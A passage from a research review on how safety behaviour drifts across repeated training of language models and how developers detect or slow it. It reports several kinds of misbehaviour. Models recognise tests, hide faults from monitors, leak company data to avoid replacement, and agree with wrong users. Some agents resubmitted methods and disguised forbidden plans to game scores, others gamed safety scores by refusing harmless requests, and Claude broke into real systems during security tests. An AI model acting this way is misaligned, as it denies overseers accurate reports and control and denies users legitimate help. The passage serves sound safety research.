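The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. Ford and colleagues attribute much of Claude's low harm score to refusals, so some of this pattern could come from a company deliberately making its model less quick to refuse. The researchers had access to the models only through the companies' APIs and say they can't trace the changes to any particular training method. The raters also changed, from 17 in the first phase to 12 in the second, although the statistical analysis allowed for differences between raters.

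Repeated testing with fixed prompts can show that behaviour has changed between releases, but under the working definition this isn't yet evidence of specification drift. Two releases under one brand may not share weights, and nobody outside the companies knows which scores they used to choose between candidates. Finding the cause requires lineage records and access to the rejected candidates.

### Traces in a model's activations

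A developer who has both the old and the new weights can look inside the model as well. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed 10,000 unrelated web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they took the activations $h$ in a middle layer and averaged the difference:

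$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{new}}_j(x) - h^{\text{old}}_j(x)\big).$$

They interpret this difference either by translating it into the tokens it most resembles or by adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary prompts. When they used the second method on a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

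To test whether these clues were useful, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning, such as false facts about baking, bad medical advice or a secret word. With the clues and five chances to question the models, the agent identified the broad aim for 91% of them. The best agent without the clues managed 39%, even with 50 chances. The agent with clues got most of the details right for only 30% of the models. A language model graded the answers.

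The clues were also still present when the team compared five of the false-fact models with their *pretrained* versions, even though the difference then included all the chat training in between. This is encouraging for long lineages, where a developer may have kept only the first model and the latest.

However, the method depends on narrow training data. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the traces, since a model trained only on baking can reduce its errors by favouring baking whatever the input. Mixing in unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training data greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the aim. Broad chat-style training left little or no trace. The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary fine-tuned models, including in research that tests detection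 methods.

The shop would probably fall outside this limit, because only a tenth of its conversations involve late refunds, and a year of training on every other kind of question also adds to the evasion.

### Whether selection favours models that only look safe

Other researchers have also raised the worry that Clymer and colleagues examined, that repeated testing leaves hidden faults behind. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, list "deceptive evolution" among the ways agents that modify themselves could amplify a security problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

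Repeated testing can leave mostly hidden failures among the remaining unsafe variants, even while hidden failures are rare among all survivors. Suppose that of 1,000 variants, 900 are safe, 90 are openly unsafe and 10 are unsafe in ways the test can't detect. Each round of testing passes every safe variant and catches 90% of the openly unsafe ones. After two rounds, about one openly unsafe variant remains, along with all ten hidden ones. The hidden variants rise from 10% to 92% of the unsafe variants, but they are still only 1.1% of all survivors.

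Selection by the test has therefore favoured hidden faults over open ones, but not over safety. For hidden faults to displace safe behaviour, they need some further advantage in each round:

| Advantage of the hidden variants | Their share after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| The test wrongly rejects 5% of safe variants | 13% |
| They leave 10% more descendants because they score higher | 57% |

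Other assumptions are that some variants start with hidden faults or acquire them during retraining, that the faults pass from one round to the next, and that the test fails to detect them for all 50 rounds. If hiding a fault lowers a model's performance, models without hidden faults have the advantage instead. Improving the test during the process, as Eicher did in simulation, makes it less likely that the faults will stay undetected.

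Drift can go undetected even if the model doesn't intend to hide it. An assistant that is evasive only when a customer mentions a gift card looks safe in a test without gift cards. A model that can recognise tests is harder to catch, because it can behave well on any test it recognises, including a new one. The belief-contrast method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help, since it measures whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. Capable models might also evade monitoring by keeping misconduct out of the records that a monitor checks.

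### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, on how it trained its current models, and on its alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

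The company's experience with earlier models is weak evidence against gradual drift. If the tests can't detect a slowly growing fault, they would have missed its early stages too, and that experience would look just as reassuring as if there were no fault.

METR assessed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker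 than the public evidence suggested.

A low estimate that rests on limited capabilities becomes less secure with each stronger model, even if the detection methods do not get worse. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR's doubts concern the evidence Anthropic presented, and METR did not test the detection methods itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing.

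A recent failure gives those doubts some support. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

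Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass flagged. The scan found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four, and incidents that nobody has found yet may be harder to spot.

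## What prevents or slows drift

Developers can try to slow drift by improving the metric, limiting how far the model moves, or changing what it trains on. Restarting from the original model, pooling old comparisons and mixing in reference data all helped in the experiments on repeated training. Developers can also try averaging several reward models, freezing part of the network, merging the model back towards the original, or teaching it the specification directly.

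### Averaging several reward models

Reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's mistakes, so a natural remedy is to train several reward models and use their average score. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best possible trained model gives each answer $y$ a probability of

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $r$ the reward. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally common at first, but a reward model overrates one of them by 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training makes that answer $e^4 \approx 55$ times as common as the other. If 16 reward models make independent errors of about 0.4, their average is typically off by only $0.4/\sqrt{16} = 0.1$, and an error of that size makes the answer 2.7 times as common. If all 16 overrate the same answer by 0.4, the factor is still 55.

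*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves the general result for $n$ reward models that come independently from the same training process. The gap in true reward between training on their average score and training on the expected score shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the reward models' errors cancel out on average, training on the average score becomes as good as training on the true reward as $n$ grows, but if they share a bias, the language model converges to what that bias rewards. At the shop, averaging reward models would only measure customers' dislike of refusals more precisely, as collecting more ratings would.

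The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate is also less useful than it seems, because the constant in front of it can be as large as $e^{2R/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is nearly five billion, so in the worst case the bound is too loose to be useful for an ensemble of practical size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments, but Coste and colleagues had already found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation in practice.

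The main drawback of an ensemble is the computation it takes, since every reward model has to score every answer. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) avoids this by copying parts of one network into eight "experts", training them on preference data, and averaging their weights into a single reward model. In tests with a reward model of about a billion weights, this method generally led to higher gold rewards than an ensemble of four, but the gold reward still fell after peaking.

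The test couldn't have revealed a shared bias, because the gold reward model was trained on the same preference data as the others. Some of the ordinary reward models were also very weak. One matched people's harmlessness judgements only 38.6% of the time, worse than chance, and the best merged version reached 50.8%.

### Anchoring the features behind refusals

Another approach keeps the metric unchanged and restricts what training can change. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) first measured the damage without any restriction. They ran two self-training methods on each of three small chat models, including Absolute-Zero, the method Shao and colleagues studied. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests before training, but only about 70–75% after 500 steps.

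Their remedy, Circuit-Anchored Evolution, holds in place the small part of the network that seems to produce refusals:

1. An auxiliary network, called a transcoder, breaks the model's activations down into many separate features.
2. The team traces which features contribute most to refusals on 1,429 prompts from three datasets, and keeps those that all three have in common. These "safety circuits" contain 1.2–1.8% of the features.
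3. Software records how active these features are in the original model on a set of reference inputs.
4. Self-training then proceeds as usual, with a penalty for changing those activations.

If $\mathcal S$ is the safety circuit and $f_i(x;\theta)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on input $x$, training maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb E_x\left[\sum_{i \in \mathcal S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_i(x;\theta_0)\,\|\,f_i(x;\theta)\big)\right].$$

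The expression after $\lambda$ is the anchor loss. If each activation is treated as the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty for one feature is its squared change divided by $2\sigma^2$.

With the anchor, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests. Liu and colleagues also tried a larger model and a much longer run:

| | Refusals, no anchor | Refusals, anchor | Capability, no anchor | Capability, anchor |
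|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

The anchor therefore reduced capability by less than half a point. A separate safety reward model, used in place of the anchor, protected refusals less and slowed capability gains more.

The effect on ordinary users is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues report that refusals of harmless requests stayed "below 18%", but they don't give the original model's rate. A support assistant that refused close to 18% of reasonable questions would be a poor product. Such refusals rise sharply when the penalty is too strong, so the penalty strength $\lambda$ matters. Liu and colleagues give it as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In their comparison of penalty strengths, even 0.5 preserved only about 90% of refusals.

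A theorem for this method guarantees that if the anchor loss is at most $\epsilon$, the average probability of refusing a harmful request changes by at most $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The theorem doesn't ensure that training will keep the anchor loss small, so a developer has to measure it. Liu and colleagues don't calculate $C$ for a real model. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires reducing the anchor loss to a quarter of its value.

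The proof also assumes that refusals depend almost entirely on the chosen features. Switching those features off in a Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing random features had little effect. The chosen features therefore matter, but refusals depend on them less than the proof assumes.

In these experiments the reward ignored refusals. An anchor would have a harder job protecting behaviour that the metric penalises, such as the shop assistant's candour. Suppose the reward rises by $g$ for each unit that a feature moves. Training then maximises $gx - \lambda x^2/2\sigma^2$, where $x$ is the distance moved, and settles at

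$$x = \frac{g\sigma^2}{\lambda}.$$

If the metric ignores the feature, $g$ is zero and the feature doesn't move. If the metric rewards moving it, the anchor limits the movement but doesn't prevent it. The choice of reference also matters, as it does for a KL penalty. If the engineers always anchor to January's assistant, the feature stops at a distance $x$ from its January value, but if they anchor to each month's winner, it can be $11x$ from that value by December.

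### Merging back towards the original

Developers can also let training change the model freely and then undo part of the change. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a safety-trained chat model on a new task, then merges it with the original model by linear averaging. The researchers tested three models on four tasks: reasoning, medical advice, coding and using software tools. Although the training data was harmless, fine-tuning made every model comply with more harmful requests. Merging often brought compliance close to its original level, and the models kept or improved their performance on the new task. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, generally weren't enough. In a Llama model, merging also restored much of the instruction-following ability that fine-tuning had damaged.

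This remedy needs no safety data or further training, only a test of several mixing weights. Farn and colleagues chose the mixing weight by performance on validation data and used models with at most 9 billion parameters. They tested only plainly worded harmful requests, so they don't know how well the merged models resist disguised ones.

Merging repairs a behaviour only if the other model has it, as the starting model did here. When Hu and colleagues merged with pretrained models instead, safety fell.

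Over many rounds, it also matters which earlier model the developer merges with. Suppose each month's training moves the shop's assistant by the same amount $u$ in the same direction, and the engineers then merge in equal parts. If they merge with January's assistant, the distance $d$ from January follows

$$d_{t+1} = \tfrac12(d_t + u),$$

which never exceeds $u$. If they merge with last month's assistant, each month still adds $u/2$, and by December the total is $5.5u$. Merging with January's assistant is much safer, but it holds back useful learning in exactly the same way.

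### Stopping at a drift threshold

*SAHOO* doesn't try to pull the model back. It measures how much the model's responses have changed and stops the process when the change gets too large. Its Goal Drift Index combines four measurements, each comparing the current responses with the original ones:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{format}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}.$$

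The weights and the stopping threshold of 0.44 come from 18 calibration tasks in which people judged which responses had drifted. The process also stops if quality levels off, the responses break essential rules, or earlier gains seem likely to be lost.

Measuring from the original responses is a good choice, because a series of small changes can't each pass the check separately. But the index measures only the size of a change, not whether it is good or bad. Even the largest possible change in meaning adds only 0.38, so the index stays below the threshold unless another measurement rises too. If the shop's assistant replaced "we can't refund this" with "we're looking into this", the index might barely move. It would rise more if the assistant started to answer in bullet points.

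In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to 189 tasks. Its quality scores rose by 18.3% on coding, 16.8% on maths and 3.8% on truthfulness, and the average drift index was between 0.32 and 0.35. All 170 rule violations were on the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

These results can't show whether the safeguards did anything, because the experiment had no comparison without them. The paper calls its comparison with unmonitored self-improvement "implicit" and argues that an unmonitored system would probably drift more. Average drift was well below the threshold, so the threshold may rarely have stopped a run, and the same model might have done just as well without it. Running the same tasks with the stopping rules switched off would settle this.

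The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many tasks converged, 27.5% and 91.5%. Each cycle gives the model a new prompt, and the paper describes no retraining, so the experiment doesn't test drift passed between rounds through weights or training data.

### Adding a little alignment data

A developer can mix examples of good behaviour into each round's training data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways of using a small set of such examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to give bad medical advice but behave well on every other subject. The medical advice represented any behaviour that a developer wants in only one setting. To protect the model's general behaviour, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

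Simply mixing these examples into the training data slightly worsened the model's behaviour on general questions. The model overfitted to the examples without becoming better behaved elsewhere. Azarbal and colleagues describe this as a form of Goodhart's law, since the examples are a proxy for good behaviour in general. Giving the examples more weight protected general behaviour, but the model then learned the medical task less well.

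A KL penalty made better use of the same examples. It penalises the model for answering those prompts differently from the original model:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathbb E_{x \in A}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,x))\big],$$

where $A$ is the set of example prompts and training minimises $\mathcal L$. One likely reason it works better is that an ordinary example teaches a single answer, whereas the penalty preserves the probabilities of all the possible answers. A commenter was surprised by the size of the gap, because the penalty should act much like extra training on the original model's own answers. The choice of examples made a difference too, as a more varied set of safety examples worked better than the original 300 when mixed in. No method avoided the trade-off between learning the task and keeping general behaviour intact.

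Their other experiment is closer to how a company might cause drift by accident. They trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which the user sometimes proposed an answer and the assistant confirmed it. The proposed answers were always correct. The model got better at maths but also learned to agree with users who were wrong, including about capital cities and medicine. A KL penalty on examples that corrected mistakes about capital cities looked promising, though results varied a lot between the six training runs.

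The examples mostly helped on subjects similar to their own. Only examples that corrected mistakes about common divisors kept the model from agreeing with such mistakes. So if the shop added honest answers about late refunds but none about warranties, it could still end up with an assistant that is evasive about warranties.

### Teaching the specification before the examples

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one explanation, and a model may learn the wrong one. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it. The model then trains on examples of the behaviour as usual.

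In an experiment that demonstrated the effect, two copies of a Llama model read documents about different specifications. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The copy that had read the affordability explanation went on to favour affordable art and transport, while the copy that had read the American explanation took more pro-American positions on politics.

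A more serious test put models in charge of a company's email. The model discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking company data. The table shows how often models misbehaved:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| After training on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| After specification documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

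The extra stage used 41 million tokens of documents, and it has to come before alignment training, so a company that rents a finished model can't add it. The advantage can also disappear with enough ordinary training. When Li and colleagues increased the training set to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Both versions then had misbehaviour rates near zero, so a harder test might still show a difference.

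OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for a related method, which trains on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The documents changed behaviour in situations similar to those they described, but the effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. They also didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Li and colleagues followed their documents with matching examples, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Still, OpenAI's results make it doubtful that behaviour taught once, early on, would survive many later rounds of training, particularly when the selection metric rewards breaking the specification.

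### Automated search for alignment methods

Instead of choosing a remedy themselves, developers can have AI agents search for one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this for ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

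1. An agent reads the other agents' results and proposes a training method.
2. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checks the code, and rejects methods that use benchmark data or answers from a stronger model.
3. The method trains a small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualifies the method if general abilities have clearly declined.
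5. The result goes on a leaderboard, and the agents build on whatever scored well.

This process follows the common loop, except that the agents revise training methods instead of models. Every method starts from the same small model, so faults can't build up in the weights from round to round. But code and ideas carry over, so if the benchmarks reward a shortcut, the agents can keep refining it.

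When the agents had only one benchmark, their gains mostly didn't carry over to others. In one search for defences against prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Of two benchmarks the agents hadn't used, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Three larger searches for defences against jailbreaks also each improved the score on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

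Some methods raised their safety scores by making the model refuse nearly everything, and in the worst case it complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The team had set a minimum of 58%, so software disqualified these methods. On one benchmark they had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed, so without the minimum, selection would have favoured useless models.

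In the main experiments, the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and their score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each benchmark. A shortcut that works on only one benchmark therefore scores zero. For example, if a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero.

The held-out results suggest that this worked. For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw and that wasn't used to rank the methods. This is much better evidence than the leaderboard scores, because each top method was the best of roughly 150, and luck alone could inflate its score by about 2.6 standard errors.

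Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another independent test for the chosen ones. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with another to draw out bad behaviour. The chosen methods reduced bad behaviour for almost every problem and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For two of the problems, the team ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. A lower Petri score means safer behaviour:

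| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Around the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in Petri came in the lower half of the range. From the middle to the top, methods kept gaining on the benchmarks but hardly improved in Petri. This looks like the flat part of an overoptimisation curve, just before the decline, but four methods per problem provide only weak evidence. The small models may instead have been as safe as this amount of training could make them.

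The best methods also beat 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the humans submitted each idea once.

A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the confirmed cheats became a reported method. However, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so a trick that one copy accepted could easily have got past the others. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a case study from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that a human researcher who knew the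 task well also failed to notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But this time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The team did reject methods that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

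*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no agent cheats. The research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that isn't aligned. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by working only on problems that already have benchmarks, so a method's success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the research. Their results don't extend to failures that nobody has learned to measure. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model would undergo in repeated development.
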